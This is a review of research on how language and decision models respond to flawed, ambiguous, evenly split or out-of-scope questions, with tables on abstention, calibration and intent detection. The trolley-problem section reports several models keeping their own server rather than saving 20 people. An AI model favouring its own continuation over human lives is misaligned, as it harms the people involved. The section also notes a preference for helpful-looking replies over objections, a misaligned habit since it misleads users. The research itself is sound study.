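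A language model that answers in text can always write that a question can't be answered, so it needs no special option for this. The broadest test of whether models do so is AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri and Bell, 2025), which covered 20 models and 20 datasets. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson about using AI, reports that larger models were little better at abstaining and that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. The lesson also reports similar newer results, including one from May 2026 in which five leading models answered 55% to 81% of medical exam questions from which researchers had deleted the correct option.

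The lesson also summarises ConfidenceBench, a July 2026 test in which the best models' stated confidence was informative on questions that had answers. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.103, compared with 0.1875 for calibrated random guessing. The trouble with flawed questions therefore isn't simply that these models' stated confidence is uninformative in general.

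A common explanation is that models detect the flaw but don't report it. The main evidence comes from *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi et al., 2026). About 100 students contributed science questions with contradictions, missing facts or false premises. The researchers tested models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable as written. They presented each question in three ways: plainly, with a hint to report anything that prevented an answer, and as a yes/no question about whether the original had such a problem. The table shows how often each model identified a problem.

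| Model | Plain question | With a hint | Asked about problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

In one example, GPT-4 was asked for the F1 score of a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on data in which half the cases are positive. These figures contradict each other. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, 85% recall means 85 correct detections, and 90% precision then means about 9 false ones. The classifier is right on 85 positives and about 91 negatives, so its accuracy is about 88%, not 95%. When GPT-4 was asked only for the score, it put precision and recall into the standard formula, 2PR/(P + R), and answered 0.874. When it was asked about problems with the question, it replied that the three figures couldn't all be true.

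The formula doesn't use accuracy, so 0.874 is calculated correctly from the other two figures. Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies by hand and found this pattern, in which the model answers the part of a question that makes sense, in about a quarter of them. In about 35%, GPT-4 did arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 12% it seemed to prefer a helpful-looking reply to an objection.

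Strict marking explains part of the gap between the first and last columns. A reply to a plain question counted as a success only if it identified the flaw and did not answer a corrected version. A model that wrote "these figures are inconsistent, but precision and recall alone give 0.874" would apparently have failed, though many readers would find that reply more useful than a refusal.

### False premises in ordinary questions

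The students wrote their questions for a collection of faulty ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) also used questions that people had asked because they wanted an answer. These came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and annotators had judged that about a quarter of them rested on a false premise. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions with a false premise and 500 sound ones from the forum.

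Wagner compared several ways to tell the two kinds of question apart. One was ordinary confidence, the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. Wagner also asked the model whether it could answer correctly, whether the answer it had given was true, and whether the question's premise was sound. Finally, Wagner trained simple linear formulas on labelled examples to predict whether the premise was false. Their input was the model's internal state, meaning the numbers inside the network when it has finished reading the question.

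| Signal | AUROC, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asked whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asked whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone, without the model | 0.59 |
| Internal state | 0.69–0.78 |

Confidence was nearly useless for detecting false premises. The models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones, so a confidence threshold would have accepted both. Asking the models about the premise worked better in four of the five, but their answers differed little between the two kinds of question. Qwen2.5-7B's mean score for the statement that the premise was sound was 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on those with false premises.

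Wagner's second dataset contains questions with no definite answer, such as philosophical ones. For this dataset, Wagner also marked the models' answers to ordinary questions as right or wrong. Confidence was lower for unanswerable questions than for those the models answered correctly, but about the same as for those they got wrong. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the ordinary questions correctly, so most of the comparison group were low-confidence errors. This helps to explain why trained readings of confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A more accurate model would make fewer such errors, so its confidence might separate the two groups better even if it treated unanswerable questions no differently.

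The advantage of reading internal states over asking the model is smaller than it looks, which weakens the apparent support for the claim that models detect a problem without reporting it. The formulas had learned from labelled Reddit questions, while the models had to answer without any examples. When Wagner instead applied formulas trained on the second dataset, their AUROC on the Reddit questions was 0.65 to 0.70. For four of the five models, that is within 0.03 of the AUROC from asking about the premise. Some of what the formulas detect may also be a statistical trace that the model cannot use. The words of a question alone predict a false premise with an AUROC of 0.59, so a predictive signal does not by itself show that a model has recognised the problem.

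### Detection or suspicion

The high detection rates may overstate how well models spot flaws, because asking separately whether a question is flawed suggests that it is, and models may go along with the suggestion. Ahn and colleagues asked their yes/no question only about faulty questions, so a model that always answered "yes, there is a problem" would have scored 100%, better than Qwen2.5's 95%.

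GPT-4 sometimes gave a bad reason for a correct verdict. In one question, a player held 561 clubs from several decks that contained 543 in total. GPT-4 correctly pointed out that he held more clubs than existed, but it also objected that a standard deck has only 13 clubs, which is irrelevant when there are several decks.

A model that flags flawed questions may just be flagging many questions of every kind, so a test should also measure how often it flags sound ones. Su and Cardie (2026) did this in *Knowing but Not Showing* for ambiguous questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They asked ten models to classify 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions as one or the other. The table adds results from two other tests. Wagner told models to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and *What Can't Jev Decide?* used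 questions about whether a summary of a log was correct.

| Flaw | Model | Flawed items reported | Sound items reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% |
| Ambiguity | GPT-4o | 80% | 62% |
| Ambiguity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% |
| Ambiguity | GPT-4 | 15% | 6% |
| Ambiguity | Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% |
| False premise | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 57% |
| False premise | Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% |
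| Outdated summary | Jev | 70% | 8% |
| Outdated summary | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 98% | 98% |

The two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5 reported flaws in sound questions about as often as in flawed ones. Their high rates in the third column therefore reflect only a general tendency to report flaws. Llama even corrected errors that did not exist. Its response to one sound question included the false correction that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

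Some of the false alarms for ambiguity might be correct, because a question that annotators found clear can still have a second meaning. Su and Cardie also tested the models on more specific versions of the ambiguous questions, which came with the dataset and are less likely to have a second meaning. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of them ambiguous. Giving GPT-4o relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the share of unambiguous questions it called ambiguous from 62% to 36%, but it also reduced the share for ambiguous questions from 80% to 62%. The passages seem to have made GPT-4o less likely to call any question ambiguous, and somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart.

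General suspicion doesn't fully explain the models' reports of ambiguity. GPT-4.1 reported ambiguity 24 percentage points more often in ambiguous questions than in clear ones, so it did detect some. When it simply had to answer, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of the ten models, about 5%, but it asked just as often when the question was clear. Models do detect ambiguity that they don't report when answering, but for GPT-4.1 the gap is closer to 24 points than to the 75 calculated without accounting for false alarms. The gap is clearest in Jev's results on outdated summaries. When asked, Jev rejected 70% of them with few false alarms, but it often followed them when it had to answer a question about the log.

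To remedy the problem, Ahn and colleagues trained a model to begin each reply by deciding whether to check the question or answer it. The version that learned from GPT outputs replied with a diagnosis to 77% of the faulty questions, with false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions about causes and none of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science exam. This difference suggests that the model detects faults, but the sound questions came from different sources than the faulty ones, so it could have learned to recognise the style of the students' questions instead. Such cues can be strong. In Wagner's study, the words alone separated the philosophical questions from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87.

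When detection is this weak, it can be better for the model not to challenge questions at all. If a quarter of the Reddit questions have a false premise, and Llama challenges 74% of those and 57% of the rest, then only about 30% of its challenges are justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Wagner got better results by using the internal state to decide when to add the instruction about false assumptions. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, so about half of its challenges would be justified in the natural mixture. Even a justified challenge may not help the user, because the model also has to identify the right error. When Wagner gave the instruction on every question, Llama raised a correct objection to 47% of the false premises and Qwen2.5-7B to 61%, according to an automatic check.

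## Options that are equally good or disputed

A question can be complete and free of false assumptions and still have no single best answer, as when either the billing or the technical team could handle a message. People can dispute whether the options are equally good for most such questions, but not for questions about dice rolls or coin flips.

### Dice and coins

If someone about to roll a fair die asks a model which face will come up, no face is a better prediction than any other, so the right probability for each is 1/6, or about 0.17. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains that the faces are symmetrical and that a throw is too chaotic for anyone to predict better in practice. Someone who could measure every detail of the throw might do better. Someone who knew that the die was loaded might too, so the even split depends on believing that the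 die is fair.

A roll of a fair die must land on one of six faces, so the conditional and unconditional readings of an option probability both give 1/6. Calibration also requires 1/6, because any face the model predicts will come up one time in six. A model that always assigns 0.70 to the face it predicts has a calibration error of 0.53, and only an even split reduces the error to zero.

Qiang Liu asked Jev about a die roll in a blog post of September 28, 2026, *Does Jev play dice?*, and it gave the six faces unequal probabilities, as Munot reports. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, tested Jev and Bongard, a competing open decision model they developed, on 18 questions with equally likely outcomes, such as a coin flip, a die roll and the suit of a card. For the coin flip, Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80, and Bongard gave each side 0.500.

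Across all 18 questions, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) was 0.769 for Jev and 0.0009 for Bongard. KL is 0 for an even split and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. An answer of 0.80 and 0.20 on a coin has a KL of only about 0.2, so some of Jev's other answers must have been much more lopsided. On a six-sided die, a KL of 0.769 corresponds to giving one face about three quarters of the probability and splitting the rest evenly. Bongard had relevant practice, though, from a final stage of training on the outcomes of simulated actions, before which its KL was 0.173. Its developers also adjusted its probabilities using questions with known odds.

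Ding and colleagues asked eight chat models the same questions 40 times each. When asked for a side of a coin, four of them, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7, answered "heads" all 40 times. For a ten-sided die, seven of the eight answered "7" at least 95% of the time. A model that gave tails a 10% chance would produce 40 heads in a row only 1.5% of the time, so the probabilities behind these answers must be very uneven. But answering "heads" every time is not in itself a mistake, because the question asks for a side and either is acceptable.

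Language models do much better when they have to write the probabilities themselves. *General Decision Models* tested models by giving them the proportions of four labels and no clue about which one was hidden. Over 100 such questions, the most common label had a true probability of 36% on average, but Jev gave it 89%. Four language models that reasoned before answering, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, a close relative of the model that always said "heads", were off by less than half a percentage point on average. Without reasoning, three language models were off by 3 to 19 points, compared with 54 for Jev.

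In another 100 questions, the models did get a clue and had to work out how it changed the odds. Jev picked the most likely label 67 times and was off by 28 points on its probability. The models that reasoned were again off by less than one point.

One could interpret Jev's 89% as the probability that its label is the best guess. The label was the best guess in all 100 questions without a clue, so on that interpretation Jev was slightly underconfident. The interpretation doesn't work for a fair coin, because heads and tails are equally good guesses.

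An even split on a fair die doesn't prove much either, because a model might split evenly on everything. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, for example whether the ratios between options stay the same when the caller removes one of them. A model that always splits evenly gets a high coherence score of 89.4, even though its accuracy is at chance. Its Brier score of 0.602 is worse than those of real models, which range from 0.145 to 0.541 (lower is better). A good test therefore needs loaded dice as well as fair ones.

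### Five copies of the same option

Equally good options also occur in ordinary tasks, and Munot made them exactly equal by sending the models lists of five copies of the same correct tool, passage or legal article. Each copy should get 0.20. The services reject identical options, so he gave each copy a random ID as its name. He sent every list in five orders so that each copy appeared once in each position, a total of 25,695 lists per model.

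One list contained five copies of a passage about Shirley Temple, for a question about the government position held by the actress who played a certain film role. The models gave the copies these probabilities:

| Position in the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

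The next table covers all the lists that the models answered (Luna refused 5%). The gap is the mean difference between the highest and lowest probability in a list, and it limits the mean top probability. If the gap is 0.18, the top probability is at least (1 + 0.18)/5 = 0.24, when four of the five copies share it, and at most (1 + 4 × 0.18)/5 = 0.34, when the other four copies are equal. The top probability also can't be smaller than the gap, because the lowest probability can't be negative.

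| Copies of | Model | Gap | Top probability | Picked the first copy | Picked the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Jev | 0.18 | 0.24–0.34 | 36% | 25% |
| A tool | Liquid d1 | 0.77 | 0.77–0.82 | 98% | 1% |
| A tool | Luna | 0.79 | 0.79–0.83 | 98% | 1% |
| A passage | Jev | 0.26 | 0.25–0.41 | 66% | 16% |
| A passage | Liquid d1 | 0.69 | 0.69–0.75 | 98% | 1% |
| A passage | Luna | 0.75 | 0.75–0.80 | 98% | 1% |
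| A legal article | Jev | 0.17 | 0.23–0.34 | 10% | 56% |
| A legal article | Liquid d1 | 0.37 | 0.37–0.50 | 97% | 1% |
| A legal article | Luna | 0.51 | 0.51–0.61 | 76% | 1% |

Jev's top probabilities here were fairly close to chance, far lower than the 0.58 to 0.83 it averaged on lists with no correct option. Liquid d1 and Luna were about as confident when choosing among five identical tools as when choosing among several unsuitable ones.

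Jev and Liquid d1 seem to use position mainly as a tie-breaker. When Munot moved the only correct tool in a list from first place to tenth, their accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points, while Luna's fell by 13. A person who had to choose one of five identical passages might well take the first one too. The choice is harmless, but a probability of 0.82 wrongly suggests that there is a reason to prefer that copy.

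When several options are equally correct, an even split would be less useful to the support desk than high confidence in one of them. A model that guesses the roll of a die is right one time in six, while a model that picks one of five correct copies is always right. The ideal probabilities are even in both cases, but the desk should distrust the first answer and accept the second. With a threshold of 0.8, the desk would needlessly send nearly all of Jev's answers about identical copies to a person. A split of 0.5 and 0.5 causes the same delay when billing and technical can both handle a message.

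Uneven probabilities do more harm when a caller needs all the correct options. For the question about whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, Munot asked for every supporting passage, so both passages with a date of birth were correct. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability of at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07. When he replaced the names and other details with invented ones, Luna switched to favouring the younger player's passage, which suggests that its preference had little to do with the question. Across all lists with several correct options, the best threshold for selecting exactly the right set was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on the model and dataset. Even with the best threshold, the selection was exactly right for at most 64% of the lists.

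### Questions with known odds

Porcedda built a dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, in which the input determines the exact probability of a statement. Some items state the probability outright. Others give counts, such as a collection of 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", and ask whether an object drawn at random is a zor. The hardest require Bayes' rule, sometimes more than once. The dataset presents 92 problems as prose, tables, ratios and so on, for a total of 365 items. The odds range from certainty to nearly even, so a model that always gives both answers equal probability would do badly.

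Each item comes as a yes/no question, as a Choice question with the options "False" and "True", and as a Score question with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". For the Score question, Porcedda numbered the levels from 0 to 1 in equal steps and took their probability-weighted average. He asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and measured how far the average was from the true probability. He reports 1 minus this distance as "overlap", so a perfect answer scores 1.

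| Jev's answer | Mean overlap with the true probability |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.918 |
| Score, weighted average | 0.886 |
| Choice | 0.764 |

The yes/no answers were off by 0.08 on average and the Choice answers by 0.24, although the questions are logically the same. The Choice answers were also less stable, changing by 0.10 on average between two versions of the same problem, compared with 0.04 for the yes/no answers. SemIf, an open model that answers only Choice questions, did even worse, with an overlap of 0.629.

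On Choice questions, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability when the statement was at least as likely to be true as false. When the statement was more likely to be false, Jev's answers were more scattered. These errors resemble its answer to another Choice question, where it gave 89% to a label with a true probability of 36%.

### A hidden share of uncertainty

Porcedda suggests that Jev's probability is really divided three ways, among True (π_T), False (π_F) and Uncertain (π_U), with

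π_T + π_U + π_F = 1

A Choice question with only two options has no place for the uncertain share. If Jev drops it and rescales the other two so that they add up to 1, it returns

P(True) = π_T / (π_T + π_F)

In his example, Jev returns 0.632 for "True". The hidden shares are 0.40 for True, 0.37 for Uncertain and 0.23 for False, and leaving out Uncertain gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63. A statement whose share is only 0.40 would therefore look more likely than not to be true.

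This could change a decision. Suppose acting on a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and passing the question to a person carries a loss of 45. At a probability of 0.632, the software would treat the statement as true, with an expected loss of 36.8. At 0.40, it would treat the statement as false, because the expected loss is 40 for "false" and 60 for "true". If the uncertain share could go either way, the actual probability is between 0.40 and 0.77. The worst-case expected loss is then 60 for "true" and 77 for "false", so a cautious user would pass the question to a person.

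Jev never returns these three shares, so Porcedda has to estimate them. He takes π_T to be the average from the Score question, which he writes as μ, and assumes that the uncertain share follows the curve

π_U = μ^α × (1 − μ)^β

The values α = 0.530 and β = 1.011 fit Jev's answers best. With μ = 0.40, the curve gives 0.37, as in the example. This model accounts for 83% of the variation in Jev's Choice answers, so there is a regular relationship between the Score and Choice answers.

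Whenever the Choice answer is higher than the Score average, some value of π_U satisfies the equation exactly, whatever caused the difference. A preference for the option "True" would also produce a missing share, so a regular relationship doesn't show that this share is uncertainty.

The estimates for an even chance make that explanation look more likely. With μ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.50 for True, 0.34 for Uncertain and 0.16 for False. Uncertainty about a fair coin would lower True and False equally, but here it lowers only False, and the predicted Choice answer is 0.76 for "True". Asking about the opposite statement could show whether Jev favours the word "True" or one of the outcomes, though neither result would suggest a third truth value. Jev would give "True" 0.76 again if it favours the word, and 0.24 if it favours one of the outcomes.

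It is also unclear what Jev would be uncertain about. When the input gives the probability as 0.40, a reader knows the odds exactly and has no reason to put another 0.37 on "I don't know". Uncertainty would make more sense on items that require Bayes' rule, because Jev may get the calculation wrong.

The best result is for the interval from π_T to π_T + π_U, which has a mean overlap of 0.931 with the true probability. A high score is easier to get with an interval than with a single number, because any true probability inside the interval counts as a perfect match, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always score 1. These intervals are 0.29 wide on average. Their lower end is the Score average, which has an overlap of 0.886 as a single number, and the plain yes/no answer reaches 0.918 without an interval. Using the curve to correct the Choice answers, while keeping them as single numbers, raises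 their overlap from 0.764 to 0.880, still below that of the yes/no answers.

Porcedda warns that an interval's overlap has to be read together with its width, and says his results don't prove that Jev has a hidden third value. The correction is useful to someone who already has Choice answers to true/false questions. For anyone who can still choose the format, a yes/no question is better.

### Labels that people dispute

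People disagree about how urgent a support message is or whether a film review is positive, but not about the odds of a fair die. If 60 out of 100 reviewers would send a message to billing and 40 to technical, a dataset with one label per message records only one of these opinions. If that label comes from a randomly chosen reviewer, the best prediction, billing, is right only 60% of the time, and a calibrated model would give billing a probability of 0.6.

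Jev is often much more confident than that. Ding and colleagues compared it with Bongard on three datasets with subjective labels:

| Task | Jev's calibration error | Bongard's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Recognising emotions | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Rating film reviews | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A calibration error of 0.48 would make a confidence threshold nearly useless for a support desk. Disagreement between people may not be the only cause of the error. A company may label its tickets by house rules that Jev was never given, and Jev's confident answers would then be wrong even if everyone at the company agreed on the labels.

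*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that Jev can't be calibrated for every user at once. For example, two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different amounts of it, and Jev gives both the same probability for the same email. Molas recommends treating Jev's probabilities as scores and adjusting them with one's own labelled examples. A question about a fair die doesn't have this problem, because the right distribution is the same for every user.

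### The trolley problem

People would still disagree about moral dilemmas even if they all had the same information. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) tested 14 decision models, including Jev and Luna, on the best-known dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Landes wrote 24 wordings of the dilemma and used each with the consequences described in two orders.

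Jev favoured pulling the lever, and 11 of the other 13 models did so in most wordings. Most people do too. Landes cites a survey by Awad and colleagues of about 70,000 internet users in 42 countries, where on average 81% of a country's respondents chose to divert the trolley.

He then replaced the person on the side track with the model's own server. For one prompt, Jev's probability of pulling the lever was 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 in three runs. For a shorter prompt that mentioned the harm to the server first, it was 0.40, 0.41 and 0.36. Changing the wording and order lowered the mean from 0.69 to 0.39, far more than the variation between runs, and reversed the decision. Because both changed at once, these results don't show which one mattered.

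With 20 people on the main track, Jev still favoured keeping the server in 16 of the 48 versions. The other models varied enormously:

| Model | Versions in which it kept the server (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Luna, Verdict | 0 |
| Clef, Winnow-12B | 4 |
| Laya | 10 |
| Jev | 16 |
| SemIf | 17 |
| Mapika 2B, Strands 2B | 22 |
| Nimble 9B | 29 |
| Clef-flash | 35 |
| JevK5 | 42 |
| Kev-4B | 43 |
| Von | 47 |

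A count near 0 or 48 means that the model gave the same answer to nearly every wording of the question. Jev, SemIf, Mapika, Strands and Nimble each gave their less common answer to at least a third of the wordings. The counts don't show how close each probability was to 0.5, since probabilities of 0.49 and 0.05 for pulling the lever both count as keeping the server.

Jev came close to an even split in another scenario, in which pushing its server off a footbridge would stop the trolley and save five people. Its probabilities of pushing were 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51, a mean of 0.52. Jev's mean top probability was below 0.7 in all three examples, so software with a threshold of 0.8 would have passed each decision to a person.

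### Whether a dilemma calls for an even split

If thoughtful people still disagree about a question after considering it for decades, that is a reason to be less sure of any one answer. A model's probability of 0.99 for one side does not seem to account for this. Its users may hold either view, and a confident verdict could push them towards one side.

Disagreement rarely supports a split of exactly 50 to 50. If the model's probability should match public opinion, it should be about 0.81 for pulling the lever when one person is on the side track, based on the survey. If it should express how likely the action is to be right, the survey doesn't settle the number, because the majority could be mistaken. Someone who has examined the arguments and concluded that saving more lives matters most can reasonably be confident that pulling the lever is right, and someone who believes it is always wrong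 to redirect a deadly threat can be confident that it is wrong, so an even split would misreport both views.

A caller can ask directly about public opinion, but the answer may not be accurate. *General Decision Models* used its own decision model to simulate American voters in the 2024 presidential election. The model reproduced most of the results by state, but its estimates of the vote shares were considerably further off.

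The server scenarios are a poor test of moral uncertainty because choosing between the cost of a server and people's lives is hardly a dilemma. Luna consistently chose to save the 20 people, which is the better answer. Jev's 0.52 on the footbridge is a mistake rather than appropriate caution, because the answer is easy.

People who disagree about whether a person should pull the lever can still agree that a model's answer shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording, such as the length of the prompt. Some changes in wording do matter morally, for example if the new version implies that the people on the track chose to be there. But mentioning the server's destruction before the people's deaths doesn't change what is at stake, so it shouldn't change the model's answer.

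Even a stable 0.5 would be hard to interpret. It could mean that both actions are acceptable, that the model can't determine which is right, or that it predicts people would be evenly divided. A caller can distinguish these cases by asking, in separate questions, whether each action is permissible (yes or no) and what share of people would choose it.

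## Small classifiers, decision models and language models compared

Most experiments on ill-posed questions test only one kind of model, so a difference between two results may come from the questions instead of the models. For example, Landes gave the trolley problem only to decision models, and Wagner gave false premises only to language models. A fair comparison would give small trained classifiers, decision models and language models the same ill-posed questions and count how often each model's confidence was at or below chance. Nobody appears to have published one. Rafe and Das (2026) come closest in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They sent all three kinds of model 200 requests that fitted none of the available options, but they report how well confidence distinguished those requests from others, not how many answers had confidence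 at chance.

### Requests outside the list

The requests come from CLINC150, a dataset that Larson and colleagues released in 2019. It contains short requests to a virtual assistant, sorted into 150 "intents", or things a user might want done, along with requests that match none of them. Researchers call these unmatched requests out-of-scope, and the journalist's message to the support desk would be an example. The test set has 4,500 in-scope requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones.

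A classifier with 150 intent classes has none for out-of-scope requests. Its developers can set a threshold on the top probability, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did for images, or add a class for such requests and train it on examples. They can also draw boundaries around the known intents and treat any request outside them as out of scope. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) takes this approach, using a small text model called MiniLM.

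Out-of-scope requests are harder to detect when they resemble ordinary ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tried to detect them from the way a language model's internal features change between layers. The method did much worse when the ordinary and out-of-scope requests came from the same dataset and differed only in meaning. On CLINC150, its performance fell sharply with a 2-billion-parameter model.

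*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared a Claude Haiku model with small classifiers that run on the user's device. They tied in overall accuracy on CLINC150. The language model recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and the paper recommends it over the small classifiers where missing such requests is a safety risk. But the language model took about a second per request, while the small classifiers took a few milliseconds at most.

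### How well confidence detects them

Rafe and Das combined the 200 out-of-scope requests with 600 ordinary ones, four for each intent. Every model had to choose among the 150 intents, so chance was 1/150, or 0.0067. Three small classifiers were trained on CLINC150's training examples. A fourth, trained on none of them, scored how well each intent's description followed from the request.

The researchers measured the language models' confidence using the probabilities they wrote ("stated" in the table) and the probabilities they assigned to the option labels ("label"). In the table, AUROC measures how well the top probability separates ordinary requests from out-of-scope ones.

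| Model | Kind | Accuracy on ordinary requests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Trained classifier | 95.3% | 0.99 |
| BERT-base | Trained classifier | 94.0% | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression on BGE-small | Trained classifier | 94.8% | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-v3, no task examples | Small classifier | 50.7% | 0.62 |
| Kev-9B | Decision model | 85.0% | 0.93 |
| Nimble-9B | Decision model | 86.0% | 0.92 |
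| Jev | Decision model | 91.3% | 0.92 |
| decider-2b | Decision model | 86.0% | 0.89 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | Decision model | 86.3% | 0.86 |
| Kev-0.8B | Decision model | 68.5% | 0.76 |
| Laya, multilingual | Decision model | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, label | Language model | 91.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated after reasoning | Language model | 92.8% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated | Language model | 68.3% | 0.65 |
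| Gemma-4-31B, stated | Language model | 94.2% | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B, label | Language model | 94.0% | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, label | Language model | 78.2% | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, stated | Language model | 75.7% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, stated | Language model | 72.8% | 0.60 |

The classifiers trained on the task did best, although they are far smaller than most of the other models. The best decision models and the best language models did about equally well, and the gap between them was far smaller than the differences among models within either group.

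A high AUROC doesn't mean a threshold chosen for ordinary requests will also reject out-of-scope ones. Rafe and Das set each model's threshold so that it would misclassify about 5% of the ordinary requests it accepted, then checked how many out-of-scope requests it also accepted.

| Model | Ordinary requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 61% | 1.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 66% | 3% |
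| decider-2b | 77% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, label | 87% | 16.5% |
| Jev | 92% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 95% | 33% |

Jev would have wrongly sent 62 of the 200 out-of-scope requests to a handler (31%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 50%), and Kev-9B only 3. But Kev-9B left 39% of the ordinary requests for a person. If the same rates applied to a support desk that gets 1,000 messages, 37 of which fit no department, Kev-9B would misroute about 11 fewer of those 37 than Jev, but staff would have to read about 300 more ordinary messages.

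The models did better when the list included an option named "out of scope". Jev chose it for 58.5% of the out-of-scope requests and 0.3% of the ordinary ones. Combining the option with a threshold lowered the share of out-of-scope requests that Jev accepted from 31% to 19.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary requests. Qwen3.6-27B chose the option for 86% to 88% of the out-of-scope requests, and with a threshold on its label probabilities it accepted 3.5% of them. However, Kev-0.8B, decider-2b, this-that-model-1.0 and Laya chose the option for at most 16.5% of the out-of-scope requests.

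*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* tested Jev with a similar option on the full CLINC150 test set. Jev recognised 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected about 1% of the ordinary ones. Rafe and Das suggest that their figure may be lower because of the wording of the option or the larger share of out-of-scope requests in their test.

### Answers near chance for the wrong reason

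Counting the answers at chance in this benchmark would have been misleading, because Rafe and Das recorded an even split, which is exactly chance, whenever a language model's reply was unreadable. In 160 of its 600 replies to ordinary requests, Qwen3.6-27B wrote an option's label together with its description, which the software didn't recognise. Each of these replies named an intent, and accepting them would have raised the model's accuracy from 68.3% to 90.7%. Recording them as the lowest possible confidence must also have reduced its AUROC, and may account for much of the gap between 0.65 for stated probabilities and 0.93 for label probabilities.

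The highest probability in a readable reply, by contrast, was always far above chance. With more than 20 options, the prompt asked for probabilities for only the five most likely, and the software rescaled these to add up to 1. The largest was therefore at least 0.20, which is 30 times chance. If a model had given one intent 0.05 and the others nothing, rescaling would have turned the 0.05 into 1.00. Stated confidence can normally fall below chance, which is its one advantage on questions with no correct answer, but the rescaling removed that advantage.

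Laya's confidence was near chance for another reason. The descriptions of the 150 intents didn't fit into its input, and it got 3 of the 600 ordinary requests right, where guessing would get about 4. Its accuracy was therefore 0.005 and its calibration error was 0.031. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so its mean top probability was at most 0.036. Ranking models by how many of their answers had near-chance confidence would put Laya at or near the top, although these requests had correct answers and it barely distinguished them from the out-of-scope ones (AUROC 0.55).

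Developers can also lower confidence through a setting called temperature, which divides every score before softmax. Kev-9B comes with a temperature of 2.3, fitted on questions with few options. Suppose one option's score is 7 points above all the others, which are equal. Without the division, its probability is 0.997 with 4 options and 0.88 with 150. At a temperature of 2.3, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.12. The model still chooses the same option, but its confidence with 150 options is now very low. In the benchmark, the setting raised Kev-9B's calibration error on ordinary requests from 0.05 to 0.38.

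### Confidence on answerable questions

Jev is not usually overconfident, so general overconfidence would not explain high confidence on ill-posed questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* sent identical requests from 37 datasets to Jev and two open language models, and measured the language models' confidence by the probabilities of the option labels. Jev scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 27 datasets and lower on 9, and higher than Gemma-4-E4B on all 37. Rafe and Das report that Jev's calibration error over the whole set was only 0.028.

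The error depends heavily on the task, though. Rafe and Das measured 0.03 for Jev on office workflows and on CLINC150, but 0.25 on four social-science tasks, such as judging whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack. Calibration also doesn't always carry over to other languages. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) used English text to choose a threshold for Jev that should have kept accepted answers 95% accurate. The threshold did so reliably in only 8 of 51 other language and country settings.

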